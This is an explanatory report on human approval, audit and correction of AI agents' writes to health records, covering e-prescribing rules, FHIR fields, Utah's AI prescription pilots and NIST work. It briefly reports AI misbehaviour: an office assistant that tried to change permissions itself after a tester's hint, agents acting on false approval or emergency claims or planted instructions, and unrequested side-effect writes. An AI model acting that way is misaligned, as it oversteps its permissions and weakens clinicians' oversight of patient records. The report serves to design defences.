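The strictest signing rules in American health care apply to electronic prescriptions for controlled substances, such as opioids. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) sets them out in 21 CFR Part 1311. The process works like this:

1. The doctor, or an assistant acting for her, enters the prescription.
2. The software displays the patient's name, the drug, its strength, the quantity, the directions and other required details.
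3. The doctor marks each prescription as ready to sign.
4. She proves her identity with two of three factors: something she knows, such as a password; something she has, such as a separate device that produces one-time codes; or something she is, such as a fingerprint.
5. The software signs the prescription and keeps a record of it.

Only the doctor may complete the two-factor step. If someone changes a required detail after she marks the prescription as ready, she has to review it again. She may sign several prescriptions together only if they are for the same patient.

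These DEA rules closely resemble a write token with a payload digest. They show that clinicians can work with a separate signature for each patient, covering specific content displayed to them. The rules also separate drafting from signing, and they call the assistant an "agent", although the DEA meant human assistants. A hospital could use the same process for other dangerous changes, such as removing the record of an allergy to a drug that once caused anaphylaxis.

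The second factor protects against an AI agent only if the agent cannot get it. A doctor in a hurry might paste a six-digit code into a chat so that the agent can finish a prescription. A device that signs the prescription itself avoids this, because it gives the doctor no reusable code to pass on. A separate device would be excessive for recording a home blood pressure reading.

### Emergency access

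Hospitals restrict some charts, such as those of celebrities, employees and psychiatric patients, more tightly than others. In an emergency, a clinician without the usual permission can "break the glass" to open a restricted chart. She sees a warning and enters a reason and perhaps her password before the chart opens. Someone at the hospital reviews the access later. American security rules for health data require hospitals to have a procedure for emergency access.

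There is a reasonable argument for letting an agent open a restricted chart in an emergency. If a patient arrives unconscious and his allergies are listed in a restricted chart, an agent could find them while the staff treat him. Refusing the agent access might cause a harmful delay.

But the control works mainly by deterrence. A clinician can lose her job for opening a neighbour's chart without a good reason, so she thinks before entering a reason. An agent has no job to lose and can generate a plausible reason instantly. It may also act on a false claim of emergency, as some models in the tests by Lee and colleagues acted on an unsupported claim of approval.

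It is safer for the clinician to break the glass and for the agent to read the chart under her emergency access, which ends after a short time. Emergency access is mostly for reading, and needing to see a patient's allergies doesn't mean needing to edit them, so each write by the agent should still require approval. If staff must give a drug before anyone can complete an order, they can use a verbal order.

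### Trials of an extra identity check

These controls all add steps, and clinicians resent steps that have no benefit. The best evidence about the controls' effect concerns orders placed for the wrong patient. Most of these errors go unrecorded, so researchers search the order log for retract-and-reorder events, in which a clinician places an order for one patient, promptly cancels it and places the same order for another.

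Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, first checked whether this pattern was a good marker of wrong-patient orders. They contacted clinicians soon after such events and found that about three-quarters were in fact wrong-patient orders. The measure misses errors that nobody notices, which are the most dangerous, so it can be used to compare systems but not to count all errors.

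The researchers then ran a randomised trial with three groups of clinicians in a large hospital system. One group saw an alert with the patient's name, gender and age, and had to confirm it with a single click before ordering. A second group had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before they could open the order screen, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*. A control group ordered as usual. Both steps reduced wrong-patient orders, but typing the details had more than twice the effect of the click.

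| Study | Step or display | Change in wrong-patient orders | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adelman and colleagues, 2013 | One click on an identity alert | 16% fewer | One click |
| Adelman and colleagues, 2013 | Re-entry of initials, gender and age | 41% fewer | 6.6 seconds |
| Green and colleagues | Dialogue that stays open for at least 2.5 seconds | 30% fewer in the short term | At least 2.5 seconds |
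| Emergency department project, 2016 | Re-entry of identity | 35% fewer | 6.2 seconds; 4.0 for practised users |

The last two rows come from *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016), which describes an eight-week project and compares its result with the earlier ones. The project had no randomised control group, so other changes in the department could explain part of the fall. But the result is more believable because it agrees with the randomised trial.

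A doctor who opens the order screen 100 times in a 12-hour shift would spend about ten minutes on re-entry at 6.2 seconds each, or just under seven at 4.0 seconds. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* puts the error rate in emergency departments at up to 2 per 1,000 orders. At that rate, with one order per session, re-entry for 1,000 orders would take 110 minutes and prevent about 0.8 wrong-patient orders, or a bit more than two hours of clinicians' time per error prevented. That time is probably justified for an opioid order but not for a routine cholesterol test.

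A more burdensome control does not always work better. Many experts believed that clinicians made these errors because they had several charts open at once, and federal safety guidance from 2016 recommended opening one chart at a time. Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues (2019) tested the idea in *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records*, with 3,356 clinicians and nearly 4.5 million order sessions. Clinicians limited to one chart and those allowed four both made about 90 errors per 100,000 sessions.

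Such limits also led some clinicians to take new risks, such as using a colleague's log-in, according to *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*. The updated guidance dropped the recommendation. This is a reason to test an approval step for AI agents before making it compulsory everywhere, and to look for workarounds such as shared accounts.

Patient photographs take no extra time to use. The study of photographs covered 2,558,746 orders for 71,851 patients and found significantly fewer wrong-patient orders when the chart displayed a picture. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found 40% lower odds of a retract-and-reorder event among hospitalized children whose charts had a photograph. Both studies are observational, and patients with a photograph may differ from those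 without. Still, it would take little effort to add a photograph to the page where a clinician approves an agent's proposal.

The trials tested people, and their results do not carry over to an agent that re-enters the patient's initials, gender and age. An agent can copy these details from the material it has just read, so if it has the wrong chart, it will enter the wrong patient's details and they will match. The person who approves the write must still re-enter the details, ideally with the patient present.

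Hospitals will also need a different way to count agents' errors. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023) reviewed 15 papers and found that retract-and-reorder was among the leading methods. It counts orders that a clinician cancels and then places for another patient, so it relies on the clinician noticing her own mistake within minutes. An agent that has finished its task will usually not check its work, so a low count could mean that nobody noticed the errors. A hospital could instead count the agent's orders that a clinician cancels and places for another patient.

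### Drafts, plans and orders in FHIR

FHIR can represent the difference between a suggestion and an order, through two fields. `status` says how far the request has progressed, and `intent` says how much authority it has. An agent's suggestion to renew a blood pressure drug could look like this, slightly simplified:

```json
{
  "resourceType": "MedicationRequest",
  "status": "draft",
  "intent": "proposal",
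  "medicationCodeableConcept": { "text": "Lisinopril 10 mg tablet" },
  "subject": { "reference": "Patient/2087" },
  "requester": { "reference": "Device/renewal-agent" }
}
```

A proposal is a suggestion from someone who does not commit to making it happen. A plan records an intention to do something but does not authorise anyone else to act. An order authorises action.

| `status` | `intent` | Meaning |
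|---|---|---|
| `draft` | `proposal` | An unfinished suggestion |
| `active` | `proposal` | A finished suggestion that authorises nothing |
| `active` | `plan` | Something the care team intends to do |
| `draft` | `order` | An order that is not ready for anyone to act on |
| `active` | `order` | An order that staff may carry out |

HL7 expects the intent of an entry, such as proposal or order, to stay fixed. When a doctor accepts a proposal, the software should create a new order that refers to the proposal through the `basedOn` field. The chart then shows both what the agent suggested and what the doctor ordered, even if she halved the dose.

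The second row of the table can cause trouble if a program lists a patient's medications by searching for every MedicationRequest with the status `active`, without checking the intent. The list will then include the agent's suggestions, and a nurse might believe that the patient takes a drug that nobody has prescribed. A hospital should check how its existing software handles proposals before it lets an agent create them.

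The server also has to enforce the labels, because the agent writes them. An agent with permission to create a MedicationRequest can write `active` and `order` as easily as `draft` and `proposal`, and one with permission to update entries can turn its own draft into an active order. To prevent this, the server has to reject these values from an agent's account or replace them with the permitted ones. A scope limited to proposals could handle part of this enforcement on servers that support it.

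### Suggestions that a clinician accepts

CDS Hooks, the standard for decision-support software mentioned earlier, puts the same separation into the exchange between two programs. The EHR calls an outside service at a set moment, for instance when a doctor is about to sign an order, and sends the draft order and relevant data. The service replies with cards. A card might suggest a potassium replacement in either of two forms:

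```json
{
  "summary": "Potassium is 3.1 mmol/L",
  "indicator": "warning",
  "source": { "label": "Electrolyte service" },
  "selectionBehavior": "at-most-one",
  "suggestions": [
    { "label": "Order potassium tablets", "actions": [ ... ] },
    { "label": "Order potassium solution", "actions": [ ... ] }
  ]
}
```

Each action specifies a type of change (create, update or delete) and contains the proposed entry. The EHR carries out the actions only if the doctor accepts the suggestion, so the service never needs permission to write.

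An agent could use this route with few changes to the standard. With the `at-most-one` setting, the doctor may accept only one of the two forms in the EHR, which avoids a double dose of potassium. The developers' log in FHIR Chat's *docs / issue/7-security* (2017) shows that they had such a rule by October 2017. A service can also receive feedback on which suggestions clinicians accept, so a hospital can judge whether an agent's proposals are good.

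The separation has two gaps. First, the EHR may send the service an access token so that it can read more of the chart. According to the log, the developers specified an ordinary bearer token, and if that token also permits writing, the service can change the record without a card. Second, version 2.0 of the standard added "system actions", which a service can return for the EHR to apply automatically. These are useful for tasks such as attaching insurance information to an order, but a hospital that wants a person to approve every change by an agent has to switch them off for that agent.

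CDS Hooks also relies on a clinician at the screen to accept its cards, so it suits an agent that assists during a visit better than one that works overnight.

An EHR vendor can go further and build an interface that stores every incoming order as unsigned, whatever the request contains. This is the strongest of these software designs because an agent cannot turn the draft into an order through that interface, even if it is confused or following a planted instruction. It is not yet known whether Epic's planned interface for other companies' agents will work this way, but hospitals will be able to check. In a test environment, a developer can send an order marked `active` through the agent's account and then look up how the server stored it.

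### Utah's prescription pilots

The obvious way to apply these controls to agents is to let an agent draft but not sign. Utah is testing how far AI can go beyond that. A 2024 law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, together with an industry's regulator, temporarily suspend enforcement of particular rules for one company.

The best-known pilot involves Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written. It can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases:

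1. A physician reviews and approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy.
2. The AI sends renewals directly, and a physician reviews each one soon afterwards.
3. A physician reviews a random sample.

The three phases resemble the progress from medical student to resident. In each phase, the AI has to pass complicated cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician.

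The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected on 20 April that it had learned of the agreement only after the state signed it. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. They argued that each renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement about side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. The state refused, saying a physician was still reviewing every renewal. The federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

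The state later published five months of results. TechTarget reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

For every 100 requests, the AI recommended about six or seven renewals that the physician was not yet willing to approve. Without review, those prescriptions would have gone to a pharmacy. They would not necessarily have harmed patients, since the state's slides describe the risk in the disputed cases as generally mild. The slides also report that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. If so, a second physician in place of the AI might have produced a similar number of disagreements.

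The physicians used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether renewal was appropriate. If the AI failed to ask about dizziness, or recorded the answer wrongly, the reviewer could have agreed with a bad decision. This makes agreement rates weaker evidence than they seem. Interviewing a sample of the patients independently would be a better test.

In *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update after about three months, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. An outside team that deliberately attacked the system had found potential vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it planned to measure most of them in later phases.

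Utah has since tightened the terms. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from the state's AI policy office, Doctronic could originally seek to leave the first phase after 250 prescriptions in total, but it now needs 250 in each group of medications, plus the office's approval. The office also reports removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative used for headaches, from the permitted list.

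Even 250 cases are few. When n independent cases produce no serious error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n:

3 / 250 = 1.2%

A group of drugs could therefore pass with a perfect record even if the true rate of serious errors were close to one in 83. According to the same FAQ, the pilot's term is October 2025 to October 2026, and any extension requires a decision. A copy from late November 2026 still described the pilot in the present tense but announced no extension.

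### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah has also approved AI renewals by Legion Health, for psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants, and by August AI, for long-term conditions. In a pilot with the state, Nolla Health's app has issued first prescriptions for acne since 5 October 2026, based on photographs of the patient's face and a medical history. It can choose from only eight drugs, all applied to the skin, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

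Physicians review the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before the app sends them. For the next 400 patients, they review the prescriptions weekly, after they are sent, and from then on they check at least 10% once a month. To move to the next stage, the app's decisions must match the physicians' at least 95% of the time, and it must not miss any "hard stop", a condition that requires a physician, as Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains. Doctronic's 91% would not meet that standard, although the two pilots may measure agreement differently.

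Monthly spot checks can miss a fault for some time. Suppose the app issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 1% of them contain the same error. A random sample of 100 would have about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of missing all of them. That may be acceptable for an acne cream that causes redness, but not for a blood thinner.

These prescriptions still carry a physician's name. Utah's office says that a physician signs every refill "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". Human staff already work under similar protocols. For example, American hospitals may let nurses give flu vaccines under a policy that doctors have approved, without a separate order for each patient. But a nurse has her own licence and can refuse when a patient looks unwell in a way that the protocol does not cover, whereas an agent stops only if its program or model detects the problem.

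HealthDay reports that John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, told the Los Angeles Times he doubts AI tools can meet the standards for practising medicine on their own. Mello found the Doctronic contract unclear about the company's accountability if an error injures a patient. The state has since said its agreements require insurance for harm caused by AI and don't limit patients' legal remedies.

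### When an agent might act without a signature

Present evidence favors having an agent draft changes to orders, prescriptions and allergies and a clinician sign them. The agents in published tests make too many errors to make such changes alone, and hospitals' controls on changes made by people show that a well-designed extra step prevents some errors with modest extra burden. Requiring a signature also makes one person who has seen the change responsible for it.

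Clinicians may come to sign out of habit, but they still have some chance of catching an error when they sign, and they lose that chance if the hospital removes the signature requirement. A hospital can increase the chance by asking the signer to enter information, as the re-entry trial did.

Exceptions could be reasonable for tasks like those in Utah's pilots. A renewal repeats a decision a clinician has already made, and an acne cream can do only limited harm. Both tasks are narrow enough for fixed lists of drugs and of reasons to stop. Few changes to a hospital chart meet all these conditions. The pilots mostly test prescriptions sent to pharmacies, so they provide little evidence about an agent that edits problem lists or allergies, where an error may go unnoticed for years.

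A hospital that wants to make an exception could follow the same sequence for one type of write at a time, and require far more than 250 cases for types where an error could be serious. It should also return to full review whenever the vendor replaces the model, because the earlier agreement rate was measured on the old model.

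## Attribution, audit and correction after a write

A clinician can sign a change that later turns out to be wrong. The hospital then has to work out how the entry was made, correct it and look for others like it. It can do this only if its systems recorded enough when the change was made.

### What to record

Suppose a patient's chart shows a home blood pressure of 124 over 88, but her monitor's memory shows 142 over 88. She may have misread the monitor, the agent may have swapped two digits, or someone may have edited the entry later. To tell these apart, the clinic needs five facts about the write:

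| Fact | What it lets the clinic find out |
|---|---|
| The agent and its model version | Whether other patients' entries may have the same fault |
| The person the agent acted for | Whose request led to the change |
| The person who approved it, and by what method | Whether anyone saw the entry before the server stored it |
| The proposed change, as the preview showed it | Whether the error was already visible at approval |
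| The stored entry, including its version number | Whether anything changed after approval |

If the preview showed 124, the patient overlooked the mistake. If it showed 142, software altered the reading after she approved it, which is a much more serious fault.

The clinic has to keep a record of the tool call the agent sent, because replaying the conversation later may not reproduce it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports from a May 2026 workshop that AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce.

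The model version can be the hardest fact to establish. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) recommends tying each agent's identity to verifiable claims, such as a signature of its current code and model, and checking them at every critical operation. A hospital that uses a model over the internet cannot check the model this way and must rely on the version name the provider reports. It should at least ask for a dated version, because a provider can replace the model behind a general name without notice.

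### AuditEvent and Provenance

FHIR has two resources for these records. An AuditEvent shows that something happened on the server, such as a read, a write or a refused request. A Provenance entry describes where a particular version of a chart entry came from. For a reading that the patient has approved, the Provenance could look like this, slightly simplified:

```json
{
  "resourceType": "Provenance",
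  "target": [{ "reference": "Observation/bp-1041/_history/1" }],
  "recorded": "2026-11-03T09:26:10-05:00",
  "agent": [
    { "type": { "text": "author" },
      "who": { "reference": "Device/bp-agent-7" },
      "onBehalfOf": { "reference": "Patient/2087" } },
    { "type": { "text": "verifier" },
      "who": { "reference": "Patient/2087" } }
  ],
  "entity": [
    { "role": "source",
      "what": { "reference": "DocumentReference/proposal-5521" } }
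  ]
}
```

FHIR uses the word "agent" for any person or program that took part. The `Device/bp-agent-7` entry describes the AI agent, including its model version. If the clinic creates a new Device for each version, old references still point to the software that made the change. The `target` is version 1 of the reading, so a later edit needs its own Provenance. The `entity` field points to the stored proposal.

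The matching AuditEvent covers the request itself:

```json
{
  "resourceType": "AuditEvent",
  "action": "C",
  "recorded": "2026-11-03T09:26:10-05:00",
  "outcome": "0",
  "agent": [
    { "who": { "reference": "Device/bp-agent-7" }, "requestor": false },
    { "who": { "reference": "Patient/2087" }, "requestor": true }
  ],
  "entity": [{ "what": { "reference": "Observation/bp-1041/_history/1" } }]
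}
```

Here `C` stands for create, and an outcome of 0 means success. A hospital can also add the write token's identifier, which links the request to one approval.

A refused write leaves an AuditEvent but no Provenance, because it produced no content. A hospital can estimate how often an agent attempts side-effect writes by counting the attempts in its own log that were made without a token in conversations where nobody requested a change.

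HL7 expects the application that makes a change to prepare the Provenance, while the server that handles the request usually creates the AuditEvent. With an AI agent, letting the application prepare the Provenance would allow the agent's own program to name the person who approved its change. The server should instead fill in the approver from the verified write token.

Health Samurai writes that the audit trail of HealthClaw, the proxy that requires a write token, shows who proposed a blood pressure reading and who approved it. HealthClaw's listed AuditEvent fields include the agent but not an approver, although an optional detail field could hold one. Even then, the proxy could not verify who approved the reading, because any program can set the confirmation header. When a patient approves a fix to an existing entry, the proxy records more. It creates a Provenance resource with the values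 before and after the change and a free-text statement of what the patient intended, though the model may write that statement, making it only the agent's account of the patient's wishes.

Health Samurai also recommends keeping clinical details out of the audit log, so that a reviewer can receive the log without seeing the chart. In place of a blood pressure reading, for example, the log can contain a digest of the change. An ordinary digest protects the reading poorly, because someone who knows the other fields could compute the digest of every plausible pair of numbers and look for a match. An HMAC with a secret key prevents this.

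The log must resist alteration too. HealthClaw's software raises an error if its own code tries to change or delete an audit entry, but this does not stop a person who connects to the database directly. A stronger design links each entry to the one before it:

hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)

Changing an old entry changes every later hash. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the hospital should regularly copy the latest hash to a system that the log's administrators cannot edit.

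### Shared accounts and delegated identity

Many connections between systems use a service account, which is an account for software rather than a person. If several programs share one, the log shows the same name for all of them. Suppose a laboratory interface, a scheduling program and an AI agent together make 5,000 writes a day, 200 of them by the agent. If the agent's model was faulty for 30 days, staff have to search all 150,000 entries instead of only the agent's 6,000.

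A shared account also hides who asked for a change. The Biometric Update opinion piece *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an office assistant that was supposed to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and a deadline was close, the assistant tried to change the permissions itself. With a shared administrator account, such a change would look legitimate, and the log would not show whose remark had led to it.

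If the agent uses the clinician's own account, her name appears on changes she may never have seen. This is a particular risk with computer-use agents.

Delegated identity keeps both names. OAuth Token Exchange, which a clinic can also use to narrow an agent's permissions, provides a field called `act`, for actor:

```json
{
  "sub": "Practitioner/318",
  "act": { "sub": "charting-agent" },
  "scope": "patient/Observation.c"
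}
```

The nurse is the subject, and the agent acts for her. If the agent passes work to another agent, the new token can nest the earlier actor inside the current one. The standard treats earlier actors as information only, so the server bases its decision on the subject and the current actor. The standard also permits tokens without `act`, which amount to impersonation, so the hospital must configure its authorisation server to include the field.

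Fire Arrow's *FHIR Authentication and Authorization Patterns for Production Workloads* recommends a similar arrangement, in which the agent signs in as a service and each request also identifies the person it acts for. It advises linking that person to a FHIR identity, so that the log contains `Patient/2087` instead of a meaningless account number. Fire Arrow applies the person's permissions to the request, but the server should also apply the agent's own, narrower role. When agents connect through an MCP server, Fire Arrow's log records that server and the person, so it needs another field to distinguish agents that share the server.

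### NIST's work on agent identity

No American standard yet specifies how to attribute, audit and correct AI agents' writes to health records. The main federal effort began in February 2026 with *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which outlines a possible project at NIST's cybersecurity centre. The paper consists mostly of questions, including how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how to make logs of its actions and intent tamper-proof, and how to tie those actions back to a person's authorisation. It considers existing standards, including OAuth and MCP, but none of its three suggested uses is clinical. It also initially left out outside agents from untrusted sources, which could include a patient's own chatbot.

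The paper received more than 600 responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). Biometric Update reports in *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* that the centre has since decided to cover consumer uses as well.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August, warns that people are giving their own passwords to agents. It names health information sharing as an area where organisations need to be able to prove who did what. The post also warns that habitual approval weakens accountability. An audit trail would record every such approval but provide little evidence that anyone had reviewed the change.

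In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October with ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its actions should go into a tamper-evident trail that it cannot alter. NIST accepts that current technology does not fully meet every principle. It plans a practice guide with worked examples, and the NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments. NIST may also extend its log-management guidance to cover AI models and forensic evidence, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. For now, a hospital can use these documents as a checklist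 but not as a contract specification.

### What HIPAA requires

The binding American rules are older and more general. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers most hospitals, clinics and insurers, and the companies that handle health data for them. Its Security Rule lists technical safeguards in 45 CFR 164.312. Three matter most here:

- Unique user identification: the organisation must assign each user a unique name or number for tracking identity.
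- Audit controls: it must have mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems with electronic health information.
- Integrity: it must protect that information from improper alteration or destruction.

The rule defines a user as a person or entity with authorised access and does not mention AI agents. Whether an agent counts as a user is debatable, but a hospital can avoid the question by giving each agent its own identifier. The audit requirement covers both logging activity and reviewing the logs, so keeping a log that nobody reviews does not satisfy it. The rule does not list the fields a log must contain, so a hospital could comply without recording the model version or the preview.

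Under the integrity standard, a mechanism to confirm that nobody has altered data without authority is "addressable". This means the organisation must adopt it if doing so is reasonable and appropriate, and otherwise must document why not and use a reasonable alternative. Such a check would not catch a false allergy that an authorised agent enters in the ordinary way.

The Department of Health and Human Services proposed a stricter Security Rule in January 2025 and took comments until 7 March. The proposal would remove most of the distinction between required and addressable measures. It would also require unique identifiers for technology assets, which include software, so it would cover agents more clearly. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule, so the existing text still applies.

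HIPAA usually stops applying when a patient sends her record to a consumer chatbot, as Health Samurai points out. The hospital must still log what the chatbot does on its server, but the chatbot's company may have no such duty for its own records.

### Undoing a wrong entry

Suppose a clinic discovers that the penicillin allergy in a patient's chart belongs to her brother. Deleting the entry would be a poor correction, because a later reader could not tell why doctors had avoided penicillin in the meantime. FHIR provides a status for this case:

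```json
{
  "resourceType": "AllergyIntolerance",
  "id": "pen-31",
  "verificationStatus": { "text": "entered-in-error" },
  "code": { "text": "Penicillin" },
  "patient": { "reference": "Patient/2087" }
}
```

"Entered in error" means that the entry should never have been in the chart. It differs from "refuted", which means that someone investigated a suspected allergy and ruled it out. In R4, the FHIR version that American systems mostly use, the entry must also lose its `clinicalStatus`, so a server that enforces this rule will reject an agent's update if it changes only the verification status. Software that reads the chart must also check the verification status, because an alert program that checks only the drug code would keep warning about penicillin.

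When an agent has damaged an entry that was previously correct, the clinic can look up the older version:

```
GET AllergyIntolerance/pen-12/_history
GET AllergyIntolerance/pen-12/_history/4
```

To undo an agent's mistaken change to a record, the clinic sends the old content as a new version, which leaves the mistake visible in the history. Restoring the old content would also erase any correct edits that clinicians made after the agent's change, so staff have to compare the versions and keep those edits. Some servers don't keep old versions. According to its wiki, HealthClaw increases the version number but can't retrieve earlier versions. The before-and-after values in a Provenance resource may then be the only way to recover the old content.

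Provenance also helps when one fault has affected many patients. If a server supports the search, staff can list everything that one version of an agent wrote since a given date:

```
GET Provenance?agent=Device/bp-agent-7&recorded=ge2026-11-01
```

A person should still review the list before anyone changes the entries, because some of them will be correct. Marking them all as errors in one operation would also be another large automated write.

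Under 45 CFR 164.526, patients may ask an organisation covered by HIPAA to amend their record. The organisation may require a written request with a reason, and it has 60 days to act, with one extension of up to 30 days. It can refuse if the entry is accurate and complete. It can also refuse if another organisation created the entry, unless the patient gives a reasonable basis to believe that the originator can no longer act on the request. After a refusal, the patient may submit a statement of disagreement.

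Good attribution makes such a request easier to decide. A clinic with the original conversation can see that the patient was talking about her brother, while a clinic that has only an unsigned allergy entry must weigh her word against the chart. Sixty days is a long time to leave a false allergy in the record, so a clinic should let staff correct an obvious mistake without waiting for the formal procedure.

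### Copies in other systems

Correcting the clinic's allergy entry does not correct copies elsewhere. Another hospital may have imported it, an insurer may hold it in a claim file, and the patient may have downloaded it to an app. Each copy is in a separate database, often with a new identifier. FHIR can notify other systems of a change only if they have subscribed, and they still have to act on the notice. Health Samurai adds that nobody can withdraw data from a model that has already trained on it.

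When a covered organisation accepts an amendment, HIPAA requires it to make reasonable efforts to inform the people the patient names, as well as anyone it knows has the information and might rely on it to the patient's detriment. Another covered organisation that receives this notice must amend its own record. HIPAA does not require a consumer app outside its scope to do so.

AuditEvents for reads help the clinic find those recipients because they show which systems retrieved the false allergy before the correction. They are less helpful for bulk exports. Fire Arrow recommends one audit record for a whole export instead of one for each entry, to keep the log manageable. The clinic would then also need a list of the export's contents to know whether it included the false allergy.

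### When the audit entry itself fails

All of this depends on audit entries that match what happened. In one of the faults that HealthClaw's developers have disclosed, they did not: a failed audit entry reversed the requested change, while the proxy reported success. Health Samurai's post does not explain the cause, but a sequence like this would produce it:

1. The proxy opens a database transaction and adds the blood pressure reading.
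2. It tries to add the audit entry to the same transaction, and the database returns an error.
3. The program cancels the transaction, which removes the reading too.
4. The program carries on and tells the agent that the write succeeded.

Cancelling the reading was defensible because it prevented an untraceable change. But the reply was dangerous because it gave neither the agent nor the patient a reason to try again. The patient is allergic to a drug that once closed her throat, so the consequences could be severe. The developers say they fixed the fault and added an automated test for it.

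There are other ways for the chart, the log and the reply to disagree:

| Change stored | Audit entry of the change | Reply to the agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Success | Correct |
| No | No | Error | Correct; the agent can try again |
| No | No | Success | A missing entry that the user believes exists |
| Yes | No | Success | A change that nobody can trace |
| No | Yes | Error | A log of something that never happened |

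WorkOS explains that developers deliberately catch logging errors and continue so that the user's action does not fail. This leaves a change with no audit entry (the fourth row). Writing the audit entry first risks the fifth row, an entry for a change that then failed.

A write and its audit entry must therefore succeed or fail together, and the server must tell the caller which happened. If both are in the same database, the server can put them in one transaction and reply only after the database confirms the commit. The server should also log failed attempts, but outside the transaction, because rolling it back would delete the entry.

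TYPO3's *ADR-036*, a design decision for web-publishing software, applies the same rule where one transaction is not enough. If the audit entry fails, the software reverses the change and always returns an error. If the reversal also fails, it logs a critical fault for a person to resolve. *Audit-First Rollback Semantics* (2026) describes a related method in which a program saves the previous state before changing anything. Reversal is less suitable for health records, because a doctor may have read the entry before it disappeared. Once other people can see an entry, the server should instead mark it as entered in error and keep the old version.

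As with spent nonces, a proxy in front of somebody else's record server cannot rely on a single transaction. A crash can therefore leave a change without a record or a record without a change, as teaching slides from UT Austin point out. The proxy can limit the damage in four steps:

1. It logs the attempt, with the proposal's identifier, before it sends anything.
2. It sends the reading with that identifier inside the entry.
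3. It logs the record server's reply as a second entry.
4. If no reply arrives, it searches the record server for the identifier and logs what it finds.

The first log entry records only an attempt, so it remains true whatever happens next. Until step 4 is complete, the proxy should report to the agent that the outcome is unknown, and the agent should tell the patient the same.

The rule could stop a nurse from recording a new allergy when the audit log is unavailable. Fire Arrow advises keeping audit records in a separate store from the chart, which protects them but means the log can fail while the chart still works. The server can avoid refusing writes during such a failure by first saving the audit entry in the chart's own database, in the same transaction as the change, and copying it to the separate store once that is available again. If the chart's database is also down, staff have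 to use the paper procedures that hospitals keep for outages, and the agent should not write at all.
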